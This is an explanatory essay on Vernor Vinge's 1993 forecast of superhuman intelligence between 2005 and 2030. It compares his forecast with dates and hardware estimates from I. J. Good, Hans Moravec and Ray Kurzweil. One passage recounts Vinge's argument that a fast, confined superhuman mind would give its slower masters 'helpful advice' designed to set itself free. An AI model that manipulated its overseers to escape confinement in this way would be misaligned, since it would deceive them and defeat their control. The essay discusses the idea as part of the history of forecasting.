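# Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and how it has fared

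## What Vinge predicted in 1993

In 1993 the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He used the term "the Singularity" for this event and the runaway change he expected to follow it. As of December 2026, about four years of his range remain.

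Vinge (1944–2024) was a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University. He retired in 2000 to write full-time, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. He had published science fiction since 1965 and thought science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the problem, because their most careful extrapolations of technology kept leading to something they could not imagine.

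Vinge made the forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he first gave as a talk on 30 March 1993, the first day of a two-day symposium called VISION-21 in Westlake, Ohio. NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored the symposium. The organisers wanted speculative ideas about the far future, and according to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), they chose four keynote speakers who had each made major contributions in two different fields. Vinge was one, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was another. Vinge cited Moravec's work on the growth of computing power as support.

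The proceedings and Vinge's website carry the original text, and the magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version in its Winter 1993 issue. An edited text with a shorter title, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), is probably the magazine version. It lacks the original's abstract, in which Vinge wrote that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Both the original and the edited text include the 2005–2030 range.

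### What he meant by the Singularity

Vinge used "superhuman intelligence" to mean any entity more intelligent than humans, whatever it consists of. He argued that progress would speed up once such an entity did the inventing. It could invent a still more intelligent entity, so each step should take less time than the one before. He compared this with the arrival of humans. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests solutions in the world itself, but humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought an entity that ran such experiments much faster still would differ from humans as radically as humans differ from other animals. This is an analogy, not a proof, and Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen after such an entity appeared.

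John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, had used the word "singularity" before Vinge. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled him saying that technology was approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, but he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Fast growth or a run of great inventions would therefore not fulfil his forecast without superhuman intelligence.

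### The dates

Vinge had made the prediction before 1993. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the passage under *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he wrote only that people would "soon" create intelligences greater than their own.

The 1993 essay contains three statements about timing that do not quite agree. In the abstract, Vinge wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," which means by 2023. In the body, he predicted the event itself, saying he believed that "the creation of greater than human intelligence will occur during the next thirty years". He then added in brackets the sentence that people quote most, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

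Vinge gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. Someone who predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" in 1963 could repeat the phrase in 1993 and move the deadline to 2023. Vinge wanted to avoid this "relative-time ambiguity". He paraphrases Platt's remark and cites it only as a private communication.

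The means to create superhuman intelligence need not arrive at the same time as the intelligence itself. Vinge expected a delay in the case of AI because writing the software would probably be a tricky process with many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. On that view, the means, or at least the hardware, could exist by 2023, and superhuman intelligence could follow some years later, still within the 2005 to 2030 range.

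The sentence in the body of the essay fits this less well because it puts the creation itself within thirty years. The most natural reading is that Vinge believed it would happen by 2023 and would be surprised if it happened after 2030. Later in the essay he wished he were regarding these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty", which hints at an earlier date of 2013, but the remark is an aside and too imprecise to treat as a forecast.

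The claim about means is also harder to check. Building a superhuman intelligence would prove that the means existed, but not building one is only weak evidence that they didn't. If someone builds one in 2029 using only computers and methods available in 2023, Vinge was right about the means, though nobody could have known it in 2023. If the builders need an invention from 2027, he was wrong.

The range has a different weakness, because Vinge attached no probability to the word "surprised". A forecaster might use that word with 75 per cent of the chances inside the range, or with 95 per cent. If 2030 passes without the event, that counts against Vinge's forecast, but how heavily depends on which probability he had in mind.

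### Four routes

Vinge did not bet on AI alone. He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- People develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. He added that if human equivalence in a machine is possible at all, more intelligent machines would follow shortly.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The interface between a person and a computer becomes so close that the person may reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent.
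- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge wrote that the first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, and he based his dates mainly on hardware's steady improvement. A later annotated reprint of the essay includes a comment that the biological route also depends on hardware, though indirectly.

Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under the term intelligence amplification, which meant using computers to raise human intellect instead of building a separate mind. He thought this was very likely much easier than pure AI. Human minds already exist, he reasoned, so the hardest development problems have been solved, and building on those minds should be simpler than working out what a mind is and then making one from scratch.

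Vinge suggested that chess tournaments admit teams of a human and a computer, and that decision-support programs take guidance from the user as well as giving it. He thought a direct link into the brain at 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke patients. A link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. He also proposed giving developing animal embryos access to simulated neural structures. Of everything on his list, he thought the Internet was advancing fastest and might bring on the Singularity first. The edited version omits this last remark. In a discussion session that NASA summarised, the sculptor Rob Fisher offered his own computer-aided work as an example of this kind of collaboration between people and computers, and Vinge agreed.

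Vinge's forecast is broader than the claim that some AI system will be superhuman by 2030. It would also be correct if a group of people working through a network became superhumanly intelligent, even if no machine did so by itself. This breadth makes the forecast easier to satisfy. It also makes it harder to judge, because Vinge gave no measure of when a network, or a person using a computer, counts as superhumanly intelligent.

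Vinge wrote that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could "probably max any written intelligence test in existence". He plainly did not think the Singularity had already come, so he cannot have considered top marks on a written test enough to qualify, at least when a human with a computer earns them.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that thinks faster than a human, a distinction that bears on how much more intelligent than a human the entity must be. He drew it while arguing with the engineer Eric Drexler, who held that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge replied that if you were locked in your house with limited data access to masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, over some years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice"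 that happened to set you free. He guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, though at that speed three weeks would amount to more than 57,000 years of thinking.

Strong superhumanity means a higher kind of mind, not just a faster one. Vinge found it hard to describe, so he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those years in about nine hours and presumably still have a dog's thoughts at the end. Rewiring its mind before speeding it up might give a different result. Vinge also suggested that strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and could copy and merge parts of themselves.

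The speakers at VISION-21 disagreed about whether speed alone makes a mind smarter, though Vinge took no part in the exchange. In the panel discussion that NASA printed, Moravec said that machines like us but faster are smarter, because they can finish problems that would take us too long. Myron Krueger, a virtual reality pioneer, added that people already measure one another's intelligence by speed. The moderator, Geoffrey Landis, objected that relativity would have been impressive even if it had taken Einstein fifty years. An audience member pointed out that the first adding machine was faster than a human at one task.

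His essay still makes it fairly clear that weak superhumanity would be enough to satisfy the 2005–2030 forecast. The dated predictions require only greater-than-human intelligence, and Vinge described the weak kind as a form of superintelligence. His argument for runaway progress also relies on speed. That is a demanding standard, because the fast system must be equivalent to a human mind. Making a chess program or an adding machine faster does not make it weakly superhuman. The strong kind matters more for what he expected after the Singularity, since he thought it the better guide to that world.

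### Claims without a date

The abstract continues: "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Vinge considered extinction one possibility, but he also imagined humans becoming their own successors, or superhuman minds treating unaltered humans kindly. In each case, humans would no longer be central. "Shortly" seems to mean very soon, since he asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after superhuman intelligence arrived. He thought the change would probably be faster than any previous technical revolution.

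He also thought the trigger would probably surprise even the researchers involved, and imagined them saying, "We were just tweaking some parameters". He explained on the panel that this could happen because developers of the largest computer systems were starting to let their tools generate partial solutions and then pick the ones that worked well, without entirely understanding the steps. He said people who made a mind this way would not understand it, just as parents do not fully understand a child.

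Vinge also made predictions about the years before the event. He expected automation to replace "higher and higher level jobs", leaving truly productive work to a smaller and more elite part of humanity. In the original version, technological unemployment was already coming true in 1993, while in the edited version it is still in the future. He also expected new ideas to spread faster. He thought the time radical ideas took to enter the general culture had fallen from decades to about eighteen months during his career, but acknowledged that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

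### How it might never happen

Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. He named two critics whose arguments, if valid, would count against it. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that human understanding involves something no algorithm can reproduce, and the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer running a program handles symbols without understanding them. Vinge also noted that some researchers suspected a single neuron does far more computing than most people believed. If so, the computers of 1993 might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

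In any of these cases, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work. The result would look like a golden age, but progress would end.

This argument has a gap. Penrose and Searle wrote about machines, and neither gave a reason why biologists could not improve a human brain or why a human joined to a computer could not count as superhuman. Vinge seems to have based his "never" on hardware, since three of his four routes depend on it. He did not discuss the fourth, biology, here.

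Vinge argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if governments try to stop it. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets there first.

### The claims as tests

Vinge did not specify how to test his claims. The conditions below follow his wording as closely as possible. Any of the four routes counts, and weak superhumanity is sufficient. "The event" means the creation of superhuman intelligence.

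| Claim | Deadline | What would count as success | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The means to create superhuman intelligence exist | 2023 | The computers and methods available by 2023 were enough, even if nobody had yet used them | Builders needed something that became available only later, or never succeed |
| The creation itself occurs within thirty years | 2023 | A superhuman entity existed by 2023 | No such entity existed by then |
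| The event does not come before 2005 | End of 2004 | No superhuman entity existed by then | One did |
| The event does not come after 2030 | End of 2030 | A superhuman entity exists by then | None exists; Vinge would be surprised, to a degree he did not state |
| Intelligence amplification is an easier road than pure AI | None | People joined to computers or networks become superhuman before any separate machine does | A separate machine gets there first |
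| Self-aware machines come after hardware well beyond the brain's power | None | Such hardware exists before the first self-aware machine | A self-aware machine runs on hardware no more powerful than a brain |
| Automation replaces higher and higher level jobs | Before the event | Machines take over skilled professional work as well as routine work | Skilled work stays with people up to the event |
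| The trigger surprises even the researchers | At the event | The builders did not expect that step to produce it | The builders predicted the step and its result |
| The change is faster than any earlier technical revolution | From the event onward | Society and technology change more in months or a few years than earlier revolutions changed them in decades | Change keeps to the pace of earlier revolutions |
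| The human era ends | "Shortly after" the event | Unaltered humans soon lose the leading part in deciding what happens | They still have it long after the event |
| Laws and customs cannot prevent the event | None | It happens despite attempts to forbid it | A ban or agreement holds, although the event was technically possible |

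## Earlier dates from Good and Moravec, and the hardware argument

Vinge drew on two earlier writers who had given dates for intelligent machines. He credited the British statistician I. J. Good with having "captured the essence of the runaway". Vinge based his own dates on the steady improvement of hardware, for which he cited Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec calculated his dates from the computing power of the human brain and the falling price of computers, while Good gave no calculation for his.

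### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

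The first step of this argument is fairly secure. If people build the best machine they can, and that machine is far better at design than they are, it can presumably design something better than itself. But an explosion also requires each machine to improve on the last by enough, and quickly enough, that progress doesn't slow down. If every improvement is harder to find than the one before, the machines could keep getting better and still level off. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but he didn't address this possibility.

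Good did address an objection about cost. The scientist B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in August 1962 that nobody needed a machine as intelligent as a man, because having children was an easier way to produce a human brain. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. On that assumption, ultraintelligent machines would arrive at almost the same time as human-level ones. Vinge made a similar assumption, also without evidence, when he wrote that more intelligent machines would follow human equivalence shortly.

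Good's term, "ultraintelligent machine", is narrower than Vinge's. It covers only machines, and only those far better than the cleverest person at everything intellectual. Vinge's superhuman intelligence can also be a network or a person joined to a computer, and it only has to be more intelligent than a human. Good expected that, for a while, people and machines working in a very close, "symbiotic" relationship would perform the best intellectual feats, but he saw this as a stage on the way to the ultraintelligent machine.

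Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his argument. An ultraintelligent machine, Vinge wrote, would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. This is slightly unfair, since Good did mention that the human race might become redundant. But Good spent little time on it, and he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

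### Good's dates

Good's first date was 1978, which he offered "for what it is worth" in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), after describing how the machine might come about. He thought that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense. For a small percentage more, they could build "the baby Newton". They could then educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

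Nothing in this sequence leads to 1978 in particular. Good expected work on AI to grow exponentially for about eight years, because programs could already play draughts and prove elementary theorems, and programmers could now change them in minutes instead of weeks. He also estimated that the human cerebral cortex has ten billion neurons, but used that number to estimate the machine's cost, not its date.

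Good considered it "odds on" that machines would not reach a ceiling, but acknowledged that he might be wrong. If they did reach one, he thought they would be extremely useful for finding information, and could translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired. His main hope for explosive progress would then be specially bred men and women, an idea close to Vinge's biological route.

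In the 1965 paper, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, though he described his conclusions as primarily his own opinions. The paper has more numbers than the earlier one, but they too concern size and cost. He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", which is about 100 million pounds, or a thousandth of the economist J. M. Keynes's estimated value to the world. He also expected people working closely with machines to achieve feats by about 1980 that would attract large grants. That timing fits a machine built in the 1980s or 1990s better than one built in 1978.

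Good returned to the subject in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), whose abstract mentions an earlier argument that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine "within a few decades".

Both 1978 and the end of the century passed without an ultraintelligent machine. The first date was openly a guess, and "more probable than not" could mean 51 per cent, so these failures are only mild evidence against Good's judgement. His method was a more serious weakness. He had a count of components and a price for each, but he did not estimate how fast the price was falling, so his figures could not produce a date.

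When Vinge quoted Good's claim about the twentieth century in 1993, less than eight years of the century remained. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised to see superhuman intelligence before 2005, so he must have expected Good to be wrong, though he didn't say so.

Good's guess about the design was more accurate than his dates. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network, learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement, and handle ordinary language very well. The leading AI systems since about 2020 have been very large neural networks trained on language. They don't use the miniature radio transmitters he suggested for connecting the neurons.

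### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec came to the question through robot vision. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that the mainframe he used in the early 1970s was far too slow to do even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. He concluded that matching the whole nervous system was even further out of reach. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, a requirement he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

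Moravec had some evidence for his view. In *The Universal Robot*, his paper for VISION-21, he wrote that pure reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robots of the early 1970s took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Carnegie Mellon had since produced two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but someone had to type in the moves. A machine that could find and move the pieces would still have been complex and unreliable.

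He explained this by evolution. Human ancestors had depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain had become very efficient at both, whereas rational thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Arithmetic or chess would therefore be a poor measure of the brain's power. Moravec instead compared the retina, which he called the best understood major circuit in the human nervous system, with computer vision programs that did a similar job.

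*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), a later article by Moravec, spells out the steps for the retina:

- About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each carries a signal about differences in light within one small patch of the image, which amounts to detecting an edge or a movement there.
- The retina processes about ten such images per second, or ten million detections per second.
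- A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one detection. Ten million times 100 is one billion operations per second.

Moravec put the retina's processing at one billion operations per second, the power of a Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the time. He multiplied that by about 10,000 to estimate the whole brain's processing at ten trillion operations per second, or ten thousand Cray 2s.

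This multiplication is the weakest step. Moravec recalled that he had scaled by the number of neurons. But his 1998 article gives the retina about 100 million neurons, so a factor of 10,000 would imply a trillion in the brain, roughly ten times the usual figure. Using the usual figure would have given about one trillion operations per second instead of ten. He later scaled by size, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and reached 100 trillion operations per second in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*.

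These three results differ by a factor of 100. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows a hundredfold in ten years, so an error of that size would move the date by only a decade.

A larger error is possible because Moravec assumed that a program could do the retina's job without simulating its neurons, and that the same would be equally true of the rest of the brain. Good's 1965 figures allow a rough comparison. Good gave the cortex about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses, or connections to other neurons. He expected computers running at a billion pulses per second to be a million times faster than the brain, which implies about a thousand pulses per second in a neuron. If each pulse at each of a thousand synapses counts as one operation, the cortex alone performs 5,000 trillion operations per second, 500 times Moravec's figure for the whole brain. Good did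 not do this calculation, and he thought a machine made of reliable components might need far fewer operations than the brain uses. Still, the estimate depends heavily on whether one counts the operations neurons perform or those a program would need to produce the same results.

### From computing power to dates

Moravec had been forecasting hardware parity for more than a decade when *Mind Children* appeared. The entries for 1974 and the end of the 1970s come from his 2004 recollection, and the 1978 entry comes from his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978).

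| When he made the estimate | Power needed | How someone would get it | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion operations per second | Link a million single-chip computers in an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, for a few billion dollars | 1984 |
| 1978 | A million times that of existing computers | Make full use of the state of the art in electronics | 1988 |
| End of the 1970s | Not restated | Build a supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories spent | 2000 |
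| 1988 | 10 trillion operations per second | Wait for prices to fall | Before 2010 for a supercomputer, by 2030 for a personal computer |

Moravec pushed his date back by at least two decades in fourteen years. This resembles the habit of AI enthusiasts that Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge, but Moravec had a reason for the change. His early dates depended on a crash programme that nobody funded. Meanwhile, he recalled, the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about one million operations per second from the 1950s until about 1990, although they became much cheaper. In *Mind Children* he assumed only that prices would continue to fall, so his forecast no longer depended on a government funding the project.

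In the book he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do the same by 2030. These dates imply that the price of the same computing power falls by a factor of 10,000 in about twenty years, halving about every 18 months. According to the essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, computing power for a given price doubled at this pace in the 1980s, whereas earlier doublings had taken two years.

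Moravec remembered the forecast slightly differently in 2004, as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. The two versions are compatible, because at the book's rate the price falls from $10,000 to $1,000 in five years, so the $10,000 machine would arrive in about 2025.

At VISION-21, Moravec used a slower rate. He wrote that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, or one doubling every two years, and that research already under way could sustain this for at least several more decades. He concluded that hardware would match even the well-developed parts of the human intellect in less than fifty years. His estimate fits an ordinary computer of the time, which performed about a million operations per second and needed to become ten million times more powerful. At that rate, this would take about 47 years.

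The same paper gives separate dates for robots' abilities. Moravec expected simple general-purpose robots with about the brain power of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, and robots that learned from experience in the following decade. Robots that rehearsed their actions in simulation would come between 2020 and 2030, and might be as smart as monkeys. They would gain most human abilities between 2030 and 2040, by combining simulation with reasoning programs. He did not expect machines that could replace people in every essential task until 2050 or later.

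Vinge and Moravec relied on the same hardware trend at the same symposium, but their forecasts differed. Vinge would have been surprised to wait beyond 2030 for superhuman intelligence, while Moravec expected robots to be at about the level of monkeys then. Part of the difference is that Moravec was forecasting robots, which have to see and move as well as think. He expected reasoning programs to be "quite superhuman" in forty years. Still, the hardware trend alone did not settle the date of superhuman intelligence, even for Moravec, whose work Vinge cited.

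### The 1992 workshop and Vinge's range

In August 1992, the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". According to Vinge, the participants generally agreed that minds could exist without biological material, but they debated how much computing the brain does. A minority thought the brain was at most a thousand times more powerful than the largest computers of 1992. The majority agreed with Moravec that computer hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that the brain was up to ten billion times more powerful than existing computers, because single neurons might each do a lot of computing.

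Ten to forty years from 1992 is 2002 to 2032, and Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 lies just inside that. He never explained how he chose his years, so any connection is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because he reported the majority's view in the same essay and cited *Mind Children* both for that estimate and for the hardware trend behind his forecast.

Vinge already believed in the Singularity before he had these numbers. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he listed his January 1983 *Omni* column as an early statement of the idea. The column appeared five years before *Mind Children*, and its best-known passage says "soon" without giving a year. In the 2005 talk, he tied the Singularity to exponential hardware growth that lasts at least long enough to create humanity's successors.

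The other workshop estimates can also be converted to dates. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, since ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024. A ten-billionfold increase takes about 33. The table below starts from 1992 and adds Moravec's comparison with the Cray 2, in which the brain is ten thousand times more powerful.

| Gap in 1992 | Doublings needed | Parity with a doubling every 18 months | Parity with a doubling every two years |
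|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 10 | 2007 | 2012 |
| Ten-thousandfold | 13 | 2012 | 2019 |
| Ten-billionfold | 33 | 2042 | 2058 |

These dates are for the largest computers. On Moravec's figures, if computing power doubled every 18 months, an ordinary computer would not match the brain until around 2027, 35 years after the workshop. The majority's wide range may therefore partly reflect different ideas about which kind of computer has to match the brain.

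If hardware performance keeps doubling every 18 months, even a ten-billionfold gap delays parity only to about 2042. Vinge thought that with a gap this large the Singularity might never happen, but this also assumes that hardware progress would level off before reaching parity.

The workshop is weak evidence for the majority's estimate. As Vinge admits, people who attend an event with that title are unlikely to doubt that machines can think. He cites the workshop only as a personal communication from Kurt Thearling, and he doesn't say how many people took part or how large each group was. The majority also agreed with a figure Moravec had already published, so their view doesn't independently confirm it.

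### Whether hardware would bring intelligence

All these dates are for hardware parity. Vinge expected intelligence to arrive later because he thought the software would take longer. He wrote that it was "probably foolish" to expect human-equivalent intelligence before hardware as powerful as the brain existed. The only exception he could think of, which he considered far-fetched, was a human-equivalent machine that ran slowly. He expected self-aware machines only after there was hardware "substantially more powerful" than the brain.

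Vinge did not say how much more powerful than the brain the hardware would need to be. If its power doubles every 18 months, it reaches ten times the brain's power five years after parity and a hundred times ten years after. For a self-aware machine to appear by 2030, parity would then have to come by 2025 if tenfold power is needed, or by 2020 if a hundredfold is. The majority at the workshop allowed for parity as late as 2032. Vinge's range therefore holds only if parity comes well before then, or if the software takes less time than he suggested.

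Moravec expected more computing power to help produce the software. In his 1974 plan, researchers would use the growing computer to evolve the algorithms. He also saw some confirmation in the 1990s, when the computers available for robotics went from one million to 100 million operations per second by the middle of the decade. Moravec wrote that robots then began to do things that had previously been impossible, such as driving long distances fast. This is consistent with slow computers having held robots back, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from faster computers and how much from better programs.

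If McCarthy was right, a hardware trend cannot date the arrival of intelligence, because the breakthroughs might come before parity or long after it. Moravec accepted that the software was a separate problem. He thought directly imitating the nervous system was very slow, and that conventional AI had solved only about a millionth of the problem. He put his hopes in robotics, where researchers could add abilities one at a time, roughly as evolution had done with animals. The plan is plausible, but he had no measured rate of progress for it comparable to the price curve for computers.

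By the early 2000s several supercomputers exceeded ten trillion operations per second, Moravec's 1988 figure for the brain, and no human-level machine followed. The delay Vinge expected could explain this, but Moravec's figure may also have been too low. Moravec pointed out that these supercomputers were not available for robotics work. If writing the software takes a lot of trial and error, the important date may be when many researchers can afford such a machine, not when the first one exists. On the forecast in *Mind Children*, that date would be closer to 2030 than to 2010, which leaves little of Vinge's range for the trial and error.

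Intelligence amplification depends less on computers matching the brain's power, because a person joined to a computer already has a human brain. Vinge gave no figure for the hardware that networks and interfaces would need, and there is none in Moravec's calculation or the workshop's estimates.

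## Later dates from Moravec and Kurzweil, compared with Vinge's

Hans Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power in 1998 and published new dates for robots a year later. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave his own dates in four books between 1990 and 2024. Kurzweil uses "Singularity" for a different event than Vinge did, and he expects it in about 2045, fifteen years after the end of Vinge's range. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is much closer to what Vinge had in mind.

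### Moravec's new brain figure

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated that the brain performs 100 trillion operations per second, ten times his 1988 figure.

One was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million positions per second, and an ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions for each position. Deep Blue therefore did the work of a computer running at about three trillion operations per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were evenly matched. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction, and could have said a three-hundredth if his brain figure had been ten times higher.

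Moravec's other check assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte of memory. Computers have usually had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, so a computer with the brain's memory would run at about 100 trillion operations per second. This matches his estimate, but the one-byte figure is a guess, and Moravec himself said the ratio of memory to speed reflects what computer buyers find convenient.

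His figure allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second. He admitted this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but assumed efficient programs could reproduce the combined work of about a thousand neurons at a time. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he called the step from the retina to the whole brain "a risky extrapolation".

### When the hardware would be affordable

Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 trillion operations per second before 2030. In 1988 he had predicted only 10 trillion by the same date. He later explained that data from the 1990s had shown computing costs falling faster than before.

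The prediction could hold even if growth in computing power slowed. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Power and Presence* that personal computers passed 100 million operations per second in 1997, so they needed to become a million times more powerful, which takes about 20 doublings. He thought computing power was then doubling every year. At that rate, they would reach the required level in 2017. Doubling every 18 months would take until 2027, and doubling every two years would take until 2037.

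Moravec expected the largest supercomputers to be more than powerful enough for humanlike intelligence by about 2008. He doubted that anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars for work any human can do, and thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

This argument works for a machine that merely equals a person. A superhuman machine might do things no person can, which could make $20 million a bargain. By Moravec's figures, someone could have had enough hardware for Vinge's event around 2008, near the start of Vinge's range, though they would also have needed the software.

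### When robots would match and surpass humans

Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2040 and surpass people by 2050. In an article for Scientific American, he wrote that the 2040 machine would move freely and have the intellectual capabilities of a human. Moravec (2003) was a little less specific, predicting human-scale robot intelligence before 2050.

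These dates leave at least ten years between affordable hardware and a human-level robot. Moravec expected engineers to spend those years on the animal-like stages he had described at VISION-21, and he now gave the computing power each would need. He still thought a lizardlike robot might arrive by 2010. It would need five billion operations per second, while a mouselike robot would need 100 billion and a monkeylike one five trillion.

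To show how fast these stages might follow one another, he compared the memory of large computers with the number of neurons in the largest animal brains. Computer memory grew about as much in ten years as brains had in a hundred million years. This compares only size, so a robot with as many bits of memory as a monkey has neurons would not necessarily behave like a monkey.

In the 1998 article, Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers slowly flood. He put arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within about fifty years.

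Like his 1993 dates, these conflict with Vinge's less than they seem to, because they are for robots and Vinge's forecast did not require a body. Social interaction is harder to exclude, because even weak superhumanity requires a human-equivalent mind, and a mind that could not deal with people would hardly qualify as one.

### Kurzweil's road to 2029

Kurzweil measures human-level AI by the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. Judges exchange text messages with people and a computer, and the computer passes if the judges cannot reliably tell it from the people. Turing left out many details, such as how long the conversations should last.

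In *Passing the Turing Test*, an excerpt from *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil predicted that computers would pass the test beyond reasonable dispute sometime between 2020 and 2070. He expected no single day on which a computer passed. Disputed reports of success would appear in the first decade of the 2000s, followed by several decades of controversy. He added that his prediction might be no more accurate than Turing's, which he took to be success by 2000.

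In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil replaced this fifty-year range with a deadline of 2029. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he recalls repeating that date in 2005 and still holds to it.

Kurzweil expected the hardware to be ready about ten years earlier. A critical blog post, *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), quotes his 1999 book as forecasting that a $4,000 computer would roughly equal the brain in 2019. He put the brain at 20,000 trillion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. In the Edge talk *The Singularity*, he described a hundred trillion connections between neurons all computing at once, which implies 200 calculations per second at each connection. Moravec's figure is smaller because he counted a program's operations rather than calculations at each connection.

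Kurzweil's forecast thus required far more computing power than Moravec's, and required it sooner. A high-end personal computer in 2000 performed about a billion operations per second. To reach Kurzweil's figure by 2019, personal computers would have had to double in power about 24 times, or once every nine or ten months.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary and critique of his 2005 book, quotes Kurzweil as calling hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient". He expected researchers to develop the software by reverse-engineering the brain, that is, by working out how its parts function and copying them. As evidence, he wrote that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were both doubling about every year.

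AI Impacts objects that this shows software progress is fast in some sense, but not that the software will be ready when the hardware is. A database of detailed scans can also double in size while researchers' ability to explain thought hardly changes.

### Why 2045 is a different event

Kurzweil's 2045 comes mainly from a calculation about computing power. In Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, the section that sets the date belongs to a chapter on the brain's computing capacity, and the software has a separate chapter. AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation roughly as follows:

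1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, a 1 followed by 17 zeros.
2. The world spends about $1 trillion a year on computing by then, enough for a billion such purchases. Each year's new computers therefore add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, so each year's production matches the whole human race.
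4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶ calculations per second. A year's production is then a billion times more powerful than all human brains.

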